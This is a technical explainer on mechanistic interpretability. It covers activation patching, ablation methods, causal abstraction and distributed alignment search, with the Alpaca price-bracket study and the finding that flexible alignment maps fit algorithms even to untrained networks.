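# Causal abstraction, path-specific effects and mechanistic unlearning in neural network interpretability

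## Neural networks as causal models, and three ways to intervene on them

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. Researchers look for parts of a network that do a recognisable job, such as tracking which name has come up twice in a sentence or holding the digit to carry in an addition. The claim that a part does a particular job is causal, because it implies that the output would have differed if the part had been in a different state. Researchers therefore test such claims by changing the network and measuring the output.

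Researchers do much of this testing with three methods. Causal abstraction tests whether a network's internal states behave like the variables of a proposed algorithm. Path-specific mediation measures how much of an effect passes through a given part or connection. In mechanistic unlearning, researchers change only the weights they think hold a piece of knowledge, then check whether the knowledge is gone.

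### Inside a transformer

Most of the networks under study are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this computation in a form that suits experiments. The model turns each token into a vector, called its embedding, which is the starting value of the residual stream at that token's position. Each layer computes an output from the stream's current value and adds it to the stream. The stream at any depth is therefore the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers.

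Attention layers alternate with multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers. An attention layer consists of several attention heads that work in parallel and move information between positions. For each token, a head gives weights to that token and the ones before it, mixes vectors from those positions in proportion to the weights, and adds the mixture to the stream. An MLP layer is a plain block of artificial neurons that works on each position separately. After the last layer, a matrix converts the stream into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns these into probabilities.

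Each head adds its output to the residual stream, so a researcher can replace one head's term in the sum without editing the others. The stream also has no preferred axes, since rotating it along with every matrix that interacts with it would leave the model's behavior unchanged. There is therefore little reason to expect a single coordinate to represent a concept, and researchers often work with directions in activation space instead. Here, "component" means any part that an experimenter can change on its own, such as a head, an MLP layer or a direction.

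### The network as a causal model

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling et al., 2023) defines a causal model as a set of variables, a range of possible values for each variable, and a mechanism for each, which is a function that computes the variable's value from the values of the others. A neural network fits this definition. Its variables are the inputs, the activations (the intermediate numbers the network computes) and the outputs, and its mechanisms are the arithmetic that the weights specify. A prompt fixes the input variables. Because a standard transformer contains no loops, exactly one setting of the remaining variables is then consistent with the mechanisms, and running the model computes it.

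An intervention replaces a variable's mechanism, the function that computes its value. A hard intervention replaces that function with a constant, so an activation takes the value *a* whatever the prompt, and the network uses *a* to compute everything downstream. A soft intervention replaces the original function with a different one. Editing a layer's weights is a soft intervention because the layer still responds to its input, but differently.

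Economists and neuroscientists can rarely do any of this cleanly. Geiger and colleagues stress that in a network, an experimenter can measure and set every variable with perfect precision. The experimenter can also run the same prompt twice and change a single number in the second run. In a sense, we already know all the low-level causal facts, because we can inspect the weights. We still lack a description that is both short enough to understand and true of the network.

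An older way to look for such descriptions is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property of the input or output from the activations. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses refusal as an example. Suppose a probe on one layer predicts very accurately whether a chat model will refuse a request. Refusal is then decodable from that layer. But an earlier layer may encode some other concept that affects both these activations and the refusal, so the probe could be just as accurate even if the layer it reads had no influence on refusal. Researchers can test for that influence by changing the layer's activations and measuring whether the refusal rate changes. The paper also cites work in which a probe was accurate, but pushing the activations along the direction it had found did not reliably change behaviour.

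### Patching one run with values from another

The basic experiment is activation patching, which copies an activation from the model's run on a source input into its run on a base input. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes three runs. The model first processes a clean prompt (the source), "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the experimenter saves its activations. It then processes a corrupted prompt (the base), "The Colosseum is in", and the experimenter records the output. In the third run, the model processes the Colosseum prompt again, but with one component's activation set to the value saved from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that component's value affects the answer. Repeating the third run for every head or layer shows where the model's activations on the two prompts differ in ways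 that affect the answer.

"Towards" needs a scale. Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference, here the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome", rescaled by the gap between the two unpatched runs:

effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

If the difference is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and 0 after patching, the effect is 0.5, because the patch has restored half of the gap. Measuring probability instead can hide components that work *against* the right answer. Probability cannot fall below zero, so when the corruption has already brought the right answer's probability close to zero, these components have no visible effect on it.

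Copying clean values into a corrupted run, as above, is denoising. Noising goes the other way and copies corrupted values into a clean run.

The choice of prompts determines what activation patching can find. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) compare several prompts to pair with "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" picks out components that handle the landmark. Patching from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" picks out components that handle the prompt's language, and may entirely miss those that recall the fact. Patching can't reveal whatever the two prompts share, because it stays the same in both runs.

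### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Ablation is cruder than patching. The experimenter disables a component and checks what the model does worse, much as a neuroscientist studies lesions. Disabling a component means replacing its term in the sum with another value, usually zero (zero ablation), the component's average over a set of prompts (mean ablation), or its value on some other prompt (resample ablation). Resample ablation is the same operation as patching, usually with a corrupted or random prompt as the source.

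Suppose that a head adds either 4 or 6 to some direction of the residual stream, depending on the prompt. Zero ablation removes the difference between 4 and 6, but it also removes the constant 5, which later layers may rely on. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) likewise says that zero ablation removes both a head's average output and its variation, while mean ablation removes only the variation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for the model. Mean ablation inserts 5, which is closer to normal, but this head never produces it. Resample ablation inserts 4 or 6. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) calls it probably the most principled option, because every value it inserts occurs naturally, and adds that it measures the average of many effects, whereas mean ablation measures the effect of an average value.

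Mean and resample ablation delete only what varies across the chosen prompts and preserve what is constant, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) explains. This helps isolate one task from general grammar processing, but a head that does the same indispensable thing on every prompt can appear unimportant.

The choice of replacement value can change the measured damage several-fold. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) separate two ways a replacement value does harm. It can delete information the model needed, which is the effect the experimenter wants to measure, and it can "spoof", or insert false or contradictory information that misleads later layers. To estimate the effect of deletion alone, they use optimal ablation, which replaces a component's output with the constant that damages performance least.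 They tested it on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, using sentences in which the model must supply the right one of two names. For the median component, the damage under optimal ablation was 33.0% of the damage under mean ablation, 17.7% of that under resample ablation and 11.1% of that under zero ablation. Optimal ablation does the least damage by construction, but the gap did not have to be this large, and its size suggests that most of the damage measured by the standard methods on this task comes from spoofing.

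The choice of ablation method also changes how components rank in importance. Li and Janson ranked the components by patching from a matched prompt with different names, then correlated each method's ranking with this reference. The correlation was 0.590 for zero ablation, 0.825 for mean ablation, 0.828 for resample ablation and 0.907 for optimal ablation.

In other cases, the choice of ablation method matters less. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that removing the five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that matter most for a set of school mathematics problems lowered performance by 40.6 under zero ablation and 36.3 under mean ablation. The difference is smaller than the standard deviation across samples. Heads with such a large joint effect may be an easy case, and this result is little evidence that the methods would agree on weaker ones. There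 is also no settled convention for ablation. Miller and colleagues tabulated seven well-known studies and found that no two had used the same procedure.

### Changing connections and changing weights

When an experimenter patches a component, every later component receives the new value, so patching often cannot show which path an effect takes. Heimersheim and Nanda describe two arrangements of components A, B and C that ordinary patching cannot tell apart. In one, A affects C only through B. In the other, A affects C directly, while B also receives A's output and boosts or dampens the result. Path patching can distinguish them because the input to each component is a sum, which lets the experimenter replace A's term in C's input without changing it in B's. If C's output changes, A affects C directly.

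Activations last for one run, so any information a model keeps between prompts must be stored in its weights. An intervention on the weights therefore applies to every later prompt, including those the experimenter never considered, and checking it takes more than one pair of inputs. After editing weights to remove a fact, the experimenter has to test whether the model still produces it under other phrasings, whether unrelated facts are intact, and whether a little retraining restores the removed fact.

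### Five claims that need different evidence

Researchers often describe the results of these experiments in the same words. Joshi and colleagues reviewed 186 claims in 50 papers and judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. The figure depends on how they mapped verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates" onto kinds of evidence, and they present the work as a pilot study. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, audited ten papers and found that none had a section stating the assumptions behind its causal claims. It helps to distinguish five claims a researcher may want to make about a component.

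*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls a component necessary if the behaviour disappears when it is removed, and sufficient if the behaviour occurs when it alone is active. It pairs necessity with ablation and sufficiency with patching clean values into a corrupted run. Heimersheim and Nanda show why a researcher needs both kinds of test, using an imaginary circuit in which A and B feed into C, which produces the answer. If C needs both inputs (an AND gate), noising any of the three components breaks the behaviour, while denoising A alone does nothing because B is still corrupted. If C needs only one input (an OR gate), denoising either A or B restores the behaviour, while noising A alone does nothing because B is enough for C. A null result in one direction is therefore weak evidence that a component is uninvolved. A positive result applies only to the prompts tested and the value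 put in, and it does not rule out other components that would serve equally well.

The claim that a component carries a share of an effect is quantitative. Changing the input changes the output by some total amount, and mediation analysis measures how much of that change passes through the component (the indirect effect) and how much bypasses it (the direct effect). The shares of different components need not add up to 100%. In the OR gate, for example, A and B each restore 100% of the behaviour.

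To claim that a component represents a variable is to say what the component's value means. Ablation cannot settle this claim because, as Geiger and colleagues observe, it can show that a network uses a concept but not how. The better test is to replace the component's value with its value from another run and check whether the output changes as predicted. Geiger's Stanford lecture, *The Emerging Causal Paradigm in Mechanistic Interpretability*, uses the example of a model that adds two-digit numbers. For 17 + 25, the schoolbook algorithm carries a 1 and gives 42. For 30 + 47, it carries nothing. If some component holds the carry, then copying its value from the run on 30 + 47 into the run on 17 + 25 should produce 32, which is the correct answer to neither sum. In causal abstraction, researchers make many such swaps and count how often the network agrees with the algorithm. However, an intervention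 can succeed without recovering the computation that the unmodified model performs, as *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) shows with an explicit counterexample.

The claim that a component stores a fact is about its weights, and patching tests it only indirectly. Patching a layer may change the model's output from "Rome" to "Paris" because that layer's weights hold the fact, or because the layer passes on what earlier weights supplied. To test storage, researchers have to change the weights themselves.

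| Method | What it changes | What it compares | Claim it is meant to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal abstraction | Activations, by copying them from a source run into a base run | The network's output after the swap with the algorithm's output after the same swap | The component represents a given variable |
| Path-specific mediation | The values that pass along chosen connections | The output with the path altered against the output with it intact, relative to the total effect | The path carries a share of the effect, or is necessary or sufficient for it |
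| Mechanistic unlearning | A chosen subset of the weights | Answers about the removed facts and about other facts, before and after the edit | The chosen weights store the facts |

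## Causal abstraction: how Alpaca checks a price against two limits

Researchers who use causal abstraction guess the algorithm a network uses to solve a task, write it as a small program, and look for the part of the network that holds each intermediate value the program computes. In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) did this with Alpaca, a general-purpose language model with 7 billion parameters that other researchers had trained to follow instructions. They studied Alpaca without changing its weights. Earlier studies of this kind had used small networks trained for a single task.

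The prompt told Alpaca to say "yes" only if an item cost between two amounts, such as 1.30 and 8.55 dollars, and then gave a price. The researchers drew the numbers at random from 0.00 to 9.99. They kept the two limits between 2.50 and 7.50 dollars apart, because Alpaca made too many errors outside that range. Within it, Alpaca answered 85% of prompts correctly. The researchers had little choice of task in 2023. They tried maths, logic and coding problems on several models of similar size, and mostly struggled to find one that needed an intermediate step and that the models could do well.

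### Four algorithms with the same answers

Wu and colleagues wrote four algorithms that solve the task.

- Left Boundary computes one true-or-false value, namely whether the price is above the lower limit. Its final step combines this value with a check of the upper limit.
- Left and Right Boundary computes two true-or-false values, one for each limit, and says "yes" if both are true.
- Mid-point Distance computes the midpoint of the two limits. It says "yes" if the price is no further from the midpoint than half the gap between the limits.
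- Bracket Identity carries the two limits forward as a single value and compares the price with them at the end.

All four give the correct answer on every prompt, so Alpaca's correct answers are not evidence for one over another. They predict different results when someone changes an intermediate value.

### One swap worked by hand

Wu and colleagues give an example of such a change. The base prompt has limits of 2.50 and 7.50 and a price of 1.50. The source prompt has limits of 3.50 and 8.50 and a price of 9.50. The correct answer to both is "no", because the base price is too low and the source price is too high.

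Left Boundary's intermediate value is false on the base prompt, because 1.50 is below 2.50, and true on the source prompt, because 9.50 is above 3.50. Copying "true" from the source into the base makes the output "yes", because the final step now has "true" for the lower limit and 1.50 is below the upper limit of 7.50.

An interchange intervention makes this swap in both the algorithm and the network. In the network, it uses activation patching to replace the activations that supposedly hold the lower-limit check.

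A "yes" from Alpaca would be hard to explain in other ways. If the copied activations held the source's final answer, Alpaca would output "no". If they held the source's price, Alpaca would compare 9.50 with limits of 2.50 and 7.50 and again output "no". Bracket Identity also predicts "no", because its swap brings in the limits 3.50 and 8.50, and the base price of 1.50 lies outside them. Mid-point Distance predicts "no" as well, because its swap brings in a midpoint of 6.00, which is 4.50 from the base price, and half the gap between the base limits is only 2.50.

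Many pairs of prompts are less informative than this one. For example, when the price is above the lower limit in both prompts, Left Boundary predicts no change, so even a swap that does nothing will pass.

### Exact and approximate abstraction

The alignment map records which activations stand for which variable of the algorithm and translates the activations into that variable's values. Call it τ. In Geiger and colleagues' theory, an algorithm is an exact abstraction of a network if intervening first and translating afterwards always gives the same result as translating first and intervening afterwards:

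τ(network on *x* after intervention *i*) = algorithm on τ(*x*) after intervention τ(*i*)

The equation has to hold for every input *x* and every intervention *i* that τ can translate.

Researchers don't know in advance which vectors inside Alpaca represent "true". Interchange interventions don't require them to know, because the copied activations come from a real run on a source prompt and so stand for whatever value the algorithm computes on that prompt. Researchers only have to specify where each variable is located and how to read the inputs and outputs.

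Geiger and colleagues also prove that every alignment map can be built by dropping some of the network's variables, merging groups of the rest, and merging values. For Left Boundary, that means ignoring nearly all of Alpaca's activations, treating the remaining ones as a single variable, and sorting that variable's many settings into "true" and "false". Left and Right Boundary also becomes Left Boundary if we drop its upper-limit variable and have the final step make that comparison. The two are the same algorithm at different levels of detail, so evidence for one does not count against the other.

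One failed swap is enough to break exactness, and networks trained on realistic tasks are unlikely to pass. Researchers therefore report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA):

IIA = swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's ÷ all swaps tested

IIA is one of many possible measures of approximate abstraction. Geiger and colleagues' general definition lets the researcher choose how to score a match, which interventions to sample and how to summarise the scores. IIA scores each swap 1 or 0 by its output and averages the scores, usually over sampled pairs of prompts. The average depends on how many of those pairs are easy, so an IIA means little without a baseline for the same pairs.

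### A variable that no single neuron holds

To run the swap in the network, the researcher has to know which activations to copy. Early studies tried groups of neurons one after another, on the assumption that each variable has neurons of its own. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, built a tiny network for which the assumption fails. It takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and computes whether both are 1. Its two hidden neurons are

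h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂
h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

and it outputs "true" when h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1.8. (The numbers 0.94 and 0.34 are the cosine and sine of 20°, so the hidden layer is the input plane turned by 20°.) The network is right on all four inputs.

Suppose we want to find where the network holds x₁. We take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, so copying the source's x₁ into the base should change the answer from "false" to "true". The neurons' values (h₁, h₂) are (−0.34, 0.94) on the base and (0.60, 1.28) on the source. Copying h₁ gives a sum of 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and copying h₂ instead gives −0.34 + 1.28 = 0.94. Both sums are below 1.8, so copying either neuron alone leaves the answer at "false".

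Swapping along a direction that combines both neurons does work. The quantity 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂ equals x₁ on every input, apart from rounding. It is 0 on the base and 1 on the source, so the swap moves the base's activations by 1 along the direction (0.94, 0.34). That gives (0.60, 1.28), whose sum is 1.88, and the answer becomes "true".

The source in this example has the same x₂ as the base, so the swap reproduces the source's whole state. With (1, 0) as the source instead, moving along the same direction gives (0.60, 1.28), a state that neither (0, 1) nor (1, 0) produces, and the answer is "true" although both original answers were "false". Copying h₁ alone also succeeds on this second pair, since 0.94 + 0.94 = 1.88, so a researcher who tried only that pair would have chosen the wrong place.

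### Distributed alignment search, step by step

We could work out the right direction in the tiny network from its weights. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in the same paper, finds the direction by gradient descent instead.

The researcher first picks a layer, a token position and a number *k* of directions. Let *h* be the vector of activations at that place. R is a matrix with *k* rows, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, so R*h* gives the coordinates of *h* along *k* directions. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, write the swap in one line, which in this notation is

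h′ = h_base + Rᵀ(R h_source − R h_base)

The bracket holds the difference between the two runs along the chosen directions. Rᵀ turns that difference back into a vector with as many entries as *h*. Adding this vector gives the base run the source's values along those directions and leaves the components at right angles to them unchanged. In the tiny network, R is the single row (0.94, 0.34).

To train R, the researcher samples a base and a source, makes the swap in the algorithm, and records the algorithm's answer. The network then runs on the base with *h*′ in place of *h*. The loss compares the two, summed over many pairs:

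loss(R) = Σ CE(network's output after the swap, algorithm's output after the swap)

CE is cross-entropy, which is small when the network gives high probability to the algorithm's answer. Gradient descent changes R, keeping its rows at right angles, while the network's weights stay fixed. Training can therefore only find directions along which copying values already has the right effects; it cannot teach the network the algorithm. A flexible enough search may still find some such directions by accident.

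Geiger and colleagues tried DAS on a small network they had trained to compare two pairs of objects and output "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The natural algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. With DAS, IIA for this algorithm reached 1.00 in the first layer. The best alignment from a brute-force search over groups of neurons reached only 0.60, so a researcher who searched only groups of neurons would probably have rejected an algorithm that the network does follow.

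DAS leaves the choice of *k* to the researcher. Alpaca has 4,096 activations at each layer and position, and training a separate R for every possible *k* would take far too long. Wu and colleagues added a way to learn the number and called the result Boundless DAS. R becomes a full 4,096 × 4,096 rotation, and each variable gets a block of neighbouring rotated coordinates whose edges are trainable. Coordinate *i* has the weight

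m_i = sigmoid((i − start)/β) × sigmoid((end − i)/β)

The sigmoid function rises smoothly from 0 to 1, so the weight is close to 1 inside the block and close to 0 outside it. During training, each rotated coordinate is a mixture of m_i parts source and 1 − m_i parts base. The researchers gradually lowered β from 50 to 0.1, which sharpened the block's edges, and rounded every weight to 0 or 1 for the final test. Where the search succeeded, the blocks shrank to 5% to 10% of the space, or roughly 200 to 400 coordinates, without reducing IIA.

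### What the search found in Alpaca

Wu and colleagues searched every fifth layer of Alpaca's 32, from layer 0 to layer 30, and tried every token from the first digit of the price to the end of the prompt. They trained each rotation on 20,000 examples, tested it on 1,000 new ones, and kept the best of three random starts. As a baseline, they measured IIA with random rotations.

| Algorithm | Value sought in Alpaca | Highest IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
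|---|---|---|---|
| Left Boundary | Whether the price is above the lower limit | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Left and Right Boundary | The same, and whether the price is below the upper limit | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| Mid-point Distance | The midpoint of the limits | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| Bracket Identity | The two limits | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

Bracket Identity's IIA of 0.72 is only about 0.12 higher than a random rotation's, while Left and Right Boundary's 0.86 is about 0.36 higher. The baseline is higher for Mid-point Distance and Bracket Identity because their swaps change the correct answer less often. Alpaca's accuracy of 0.85 is a rough ceiling on IIA, since a model that makes mistakes on ordinary prompts will also make them after a swap. Left Boundary exceeds this ceiling at 0.90, which Wu and colleagues explain by saying that a swap can occasionally put the model in a better state than its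 own. The table reports results from the best place and the best random start for each algorithm, which inflates all four scores.

The two boundary algorithms had high IIA at some locations and close to baseline at others. IIA was high at layer 10 on token 75, just after the price. It dropped suddenly on tokens 76 to 79 and was high again in the upper layers on the last token, where Alpaca produces its answer. Wu and colleagues conclude that Alpaca has finished both checks by around layer 10 and later copies the results to the last token. This is plausible because an attention head at the last token can read token 75 directly. The scores for Mid-point Distance and Bracket Identity did not show this pattern.

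Wu and colleagues also tested Left and Right Boundary on 1,000 prompts that Alpaca got wrong. IIA was 0.71, compared with an accuracy of zero, and they take this difference as a sign that Alpaca uses the same mechanism when it fails. But zero is too low a baseline. There are only two possible answers, so whenever the swap should reverse the correct answer, Alpaca's wrong answer to the base prompt already matches the expected result. A swap that did nothing would therefore also score well above zero. The pattern across layers and positions is better evidence, because it correlated at 0.84 with the pattern in the main experiment.

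### Tests on changed prompts

A rotation with millions of trainable numbers might fit quirks of the training prompts. Wu and colleagues therefore kept the learned rotations fixed and changed the prompts.

They first trained a rotation for Left Boundary with the limits fixed at 5.49 and 8.49, then tested it with limits of 2.51 and 5.51. IIA was 0.94 on the old limits and 0.95 on the new ones, about the same as Alpaca's accuracy on each. A direction that encoded "above 5.49 dollars" would have failed on the new limits, so the rotation seems to have captured the result of the comparison.

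Next they put irrelevant sentences, such as one about pigeons that love rooftop cinema, in front of the instruction. This shifted every later token. The rotations for Left and Right Boundary still reached 0.83, and Alpaca's accuracy was 0.84.

The last change replaced the answers "yes" and "no" with "True" and "False". IIA was again 0.83. This rules out one explanation of the main finding, that the rotation had merely found a direction that raises the probability of the word "yes". The old and new patterns of scores differed most in the top layers at the last token, which suggests that the choice of answer word enters the computation late.

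A control with an untrained copy of LLaMA, the model Alpaca was made from, shows the value of these tests most clearly. Boundless DAS reached an IIA of up to 0.69 on this copy, close to the 0.66 that always giving the most frequent answer would score. On the changed prompts, the IIA fell to zero.

### What it means to reject or accept an algorithm

A low IIA doesn't rule out that the network represents the variable. Wu and colleagues point out that the network may encode it nonlinearly, in which case no rotation can isolate it. The variable could also be spread over several tokens, but they searched one token at a time because a joint rotation over ten tokens would have needed 1.6 billion parameters.

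The researchers' choice of token positions matters even more for the two algorithms they rejected. The limits come before the price in the prompt, so Alpaca could compute their midpoint while processing the limits and keep the result on those earlier tokens, where the researchers did not look. The low scores make it unlikely that Alpaca holds the midpoint or the pair of limits in a linear subspace of a single token from the price onwards, but they provide much less evidence about earlier tokens.

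A high IIA is evidence for the algorithm on the kinds of prompts tested. Wu and colleagues say that a score of 100% would establish a correct description of the network, though perhaps one of several. Alpaca scores lower, and we cannot tell from its scores how much of the shortfall comes from its ordinary mistakes and how much from the algorithm being an incomplete description.

A perfect score can leave it unclear what a variable means. Geiger and colleagues studied a version of BERT, an earlier language model, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The sentences in each pair differed by one word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS found a subspace that seemed to hold whether the first word implies the second, with an IIA of 1.00. They then trained a second rotation inside that subspace and found that it split almost perfectly into one part for each word. The subspace stored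 the two words separately, before any comparison between them. The same test on the network that compares pairs of objects gave scores of about 0.50, which is chance, so that network did seem to store the result of its comparison.

Wu and colleagues did not try to split Alpaca's variables in this way. A true-or-false value needs only one direction, and blocks of 200 to 400 coordinates can hold much more. So the coordinates at layer 10 may hold either the outcome of the lower-limit check or the numbers that a later layer uses to compute it.

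### From one score to a division of the inputs

Most candidate algorithms score well above the baseline but well below 1, and recent work has concentrated on this middle range. Pîslar and colleagues ask whether an algorithm for which 70% of swaps succeed is mostly right or a misleading account of what the network does.

They fine-tuned GPT-2 small to add three numbers X, Y and Z, each from 1 to 10, and used DAS to look for partial sums. Up to layer 4, the model holds the three numbers separately. By layer 11, only the total is left. In between, no partial sum fits all inputs, although X + Y fits better than the other two pairs. This is probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so at Y it has information about X but not Z. The model moves from one stage to the next gradually, and at a given layer it can be further along on some inputs than others.

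Pîslar and colleagues therefore combine several algorithms into one that follows different procedures for different inputs. Some inputs go to a trivial algorithm that specifies no intermediate steps. They call the share of inputs that go to the other algorithms the *strength* of the hypothesis. Strength trades off against IIA. If every input goes to the trivial algorithm, IIA is perfect, but the hypothesis doesn't describe any intermediate steps.

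They assign inputs to algorithms by testing swaps between every two inputs in both directions. For each algorithm, they start with the inputs whose swaps succeed most often and add others as long as the average success rate stays above a chosen threshold. They assign the largest resulting set of inputs to its algorithm, then repeat the procedure on the rest. In a second task, GPT-2 small evaluated logical expressions with "and", "or" and "not". One combination of algorithms covered 88% of the 64 possible inputs with every swap successful, while each of its algorithms alone covered less than half. But at a threshold of 80%, single algorithms already covered every input, so combining them gained nothing.

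A researcher can always improve the fit by grouping inputs according to which swaps worked. The division is more informative if the inputs in a group share a property the researcher can name. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) look for such a property and use it to correct the algorithm.

They keep only the inputs that the model answers correctly, so that ordinary mistakes do not lower the score. After finding an alignment with a middling IIA, they search for a large group of inputs in which at least 98% of pairs give the predicted result when values are swapped in both directions. They then train a classifier to predict from an input's features whether it belongs to the group. If the classifier works on new inputs, the division is unlikely to be an accident of the sample.

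Their worked example is a GPT-2 small model fine-tuned to compute (A and B) or C, where A, B and C are simple comparisons between tokens. Li and colleagues deliberately started with an algorithm that had no intermediate steps and looked for the final answer in the model's activations. At layer 7, DAS found a place where IIA was about 0.78. Nearly all the inputs in the well-explained group had "A and B" false, while most of the inputs outside it had "A and B" true. When "A and B" is false, the answer is C, so activations that track only C look as if they hold the answer.

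This suggested that "A and B" was a missing variable. The researchers added it to the algorithm, and DAS found it with near-perfect IIA at a later token in the same layer. They then repeated the procedure on a weaker match for "A and B" in layer 5 and found A as a separate variable. They recovered the full algorithm without specifying it in advance, which the method used on Alpaca could not do.

High IIA within a group can still be misleading. When "A and B" is true, the answer is true whatever C is, so swaps between two such inputs should not change the answer, and almost any alignment will pass. In this example, the informative results are the failed swaps between the groups.

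### Finding the place without training a rotation everywhere

The other practical problem with DAS is the amount of computation it takes. It has done well in benchmark comparisons, but it needs a separate training run for each place a variable might be. One run on Alpaca took about an hour and a half on a single GPU, and the full set of experiments took roughly two weeks on 16 GPUs.

In *PLOT*, Chang, Datla and Goldfeld (2026) first narrow down the places to consider. For many pairs of inputs, they record how the algorithm's output changes when they swap the value of one of its variables. They do the same for each candidate place in the network, which might be a whole layer at one token or a small group of directions within it. This gives each variable and each place a list of effects on the output, and if a place holds a variable, their lists should look alike.

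They match the lists by optimal transport, which finds the way to move one distribution onto another with the smallest total penalty. Here, the penalty for matching a variable to a place is the squared distance between their lists. The method matches all variables at once and can divide one variable among several places. In one version, irrelevant places can go unmatched. The search can run in stages, first over tokens and layers and then over smaller groups of directions inside the best ones. The researchers use a second set of input pairs to choose how many places to include and how strongly to intervene, and a third to measure IIA.

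On multiple-choice questions with Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, this procedure came within 3.5 percentage points of DAS without training any rotation. Running DAS only in the places the procedure chose gave accuracy close to that of the full search in about a twentieth of the time. On a small recurrent network that adds 4-bit binary numbers, the same combination matched the full search and was about 3.6 times faster. The researcher still has to supply the algorithm. Chang and colleagues also caution that a high IIA supports the match only on the input pairs tested and does not by itself establish an exact abstraction.

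## High alignment scores without the mechanism: untrained networks and the carry digit

DAS considers only rotations of activation space, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any invertible function as the alignment map. The function turns each activation vector into a code. The researcher swaps part of the code between two runs and converts the result back into an activation vector. Rotations miss variables that a network encodes nonlinearly. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which language models arrange the days of the week on a circle and numbers on a helix.

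More flexible maps could find variables like these. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, allowing every possible map lets researchers fit any algorithm for a task to any network that solves it.

### A map that works as a lookup table

The proof needs five assumptions.

- The possible inputs are countable, meaning that they could go into a numbered list. Text prompts meet this condition.
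- Two different inputs never produce identical activations at any layer. For a transformer with random initial weights and unlimited numerical precision, this is true with probability 1.
- At every layer, each possible answer has some activation vector that would make the network give it. This can fail in theory for models with very large vocabularies, but it seems to hold in practice.
- The network is big enough to give each of the algorithm's variables a neuron of its own, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
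- The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, there is an alignment map for which every interchange intervention gives the answer that the algorithm predicts. IIA is then 100%.

The proof constructs the map layer by layer. It assigns each activation vector that can occur a code in which each number alone identifies the vector. This is possible because only countably many vectors can occur and there are uncountably many real numbers. Suppose that one layer's code is (7, 7, 7) on the base prompt and (9, 9, 9) on the source prompt. Swapping in the source's first number gives (9, 7, 7), which no ordinary run produces. This mixed code still identifies both prompts, so it determines what the algorithm would answer after the same swap. The map can therefore convert (9, 7, 7) into any unused activation vector that makes the network give that answer. Such a vector always exists, because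 uncountably many vectors lead to each answer and ordinary runs use only countably many of them.

For the pair of Alpaca prompts in the previous section, Left Boundary predicts "yes" after the swap and Mid-point Distance predicts "no". A map built for Left Boundary converts the code (9, 7, 7) into a vector that produces "yes", and a map built for Mid-point Distance converts the same code into a vector that produces "no". Both algorithms would score 100%, so the experiment could not distinguish them.

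This map stores the algorithm's answers itself and uses the network only to output them, so it does not explain the network. Sutter, Minder and colleagues call it a form of extreme overfitting, and they point out that the theorem does not show that such a map can be learned from a limited set of examples. They therefore trained flexible maps to see how closely practice follows the theory.

### Flexible maps on untrained networks

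The researchers' main task was comparing two pairs of objects, a task on which Geiger and colleagues had tried DAS. The network had three layers of 16 neurons. The researchers replaced DAS's rotation with a reversible neural network, whose flexibility they could adjust by changing its size.

With rotations, IIA for the natural algorithm dropped substantially in the third layer. A researcher would normally infer that the result for each pair is easy to find in the early layers and harder later. With the flexible map, IIA was close to perfect in all three layers, so the difference between layers disappeared.

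They then applied the maps to networks with random initial weights, which had not learned to compare anything. In the best of five runs, the most flexible map still reached an IIA of more than 80% in the first layer, compared with about 50% for guessing.

The results for language models were starker. The experiments used Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, which had to supply the recipient's name in sentences where one of two named people gives something to the other. The proposed algorithm has a single variable, which records the order in which the names appear. A flexible map at the middle layer reached an IIA of 100% on untrained models of every size. It also aligned the algorithm, though less completely, with the fully trained models of 31 million and 70 million parameters, which never learn the task.

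These networks don't solve the task, so they violate the theorem's fifth assumption. They can still score 100% on IIA because IIA measures only the network's behavior after a swap, which the alignment map can influence. Without a swap, the map has no effect because it is invertible and returns the original activations, so the network makes the same errors as before.

Flexible maps have practical limits. For the pair-comparison task, Sutter, Minder and colleagues also tried an algorithm whose only variable is an exact copy of the first object. IIA stayed near 50% with every kind of map, even though the theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists. The flexible map scored no more than 55% on its own training examples when there were 1.28 million of them. With 1,000 training examples, it scored over 99% on them, presumably by memorising them.

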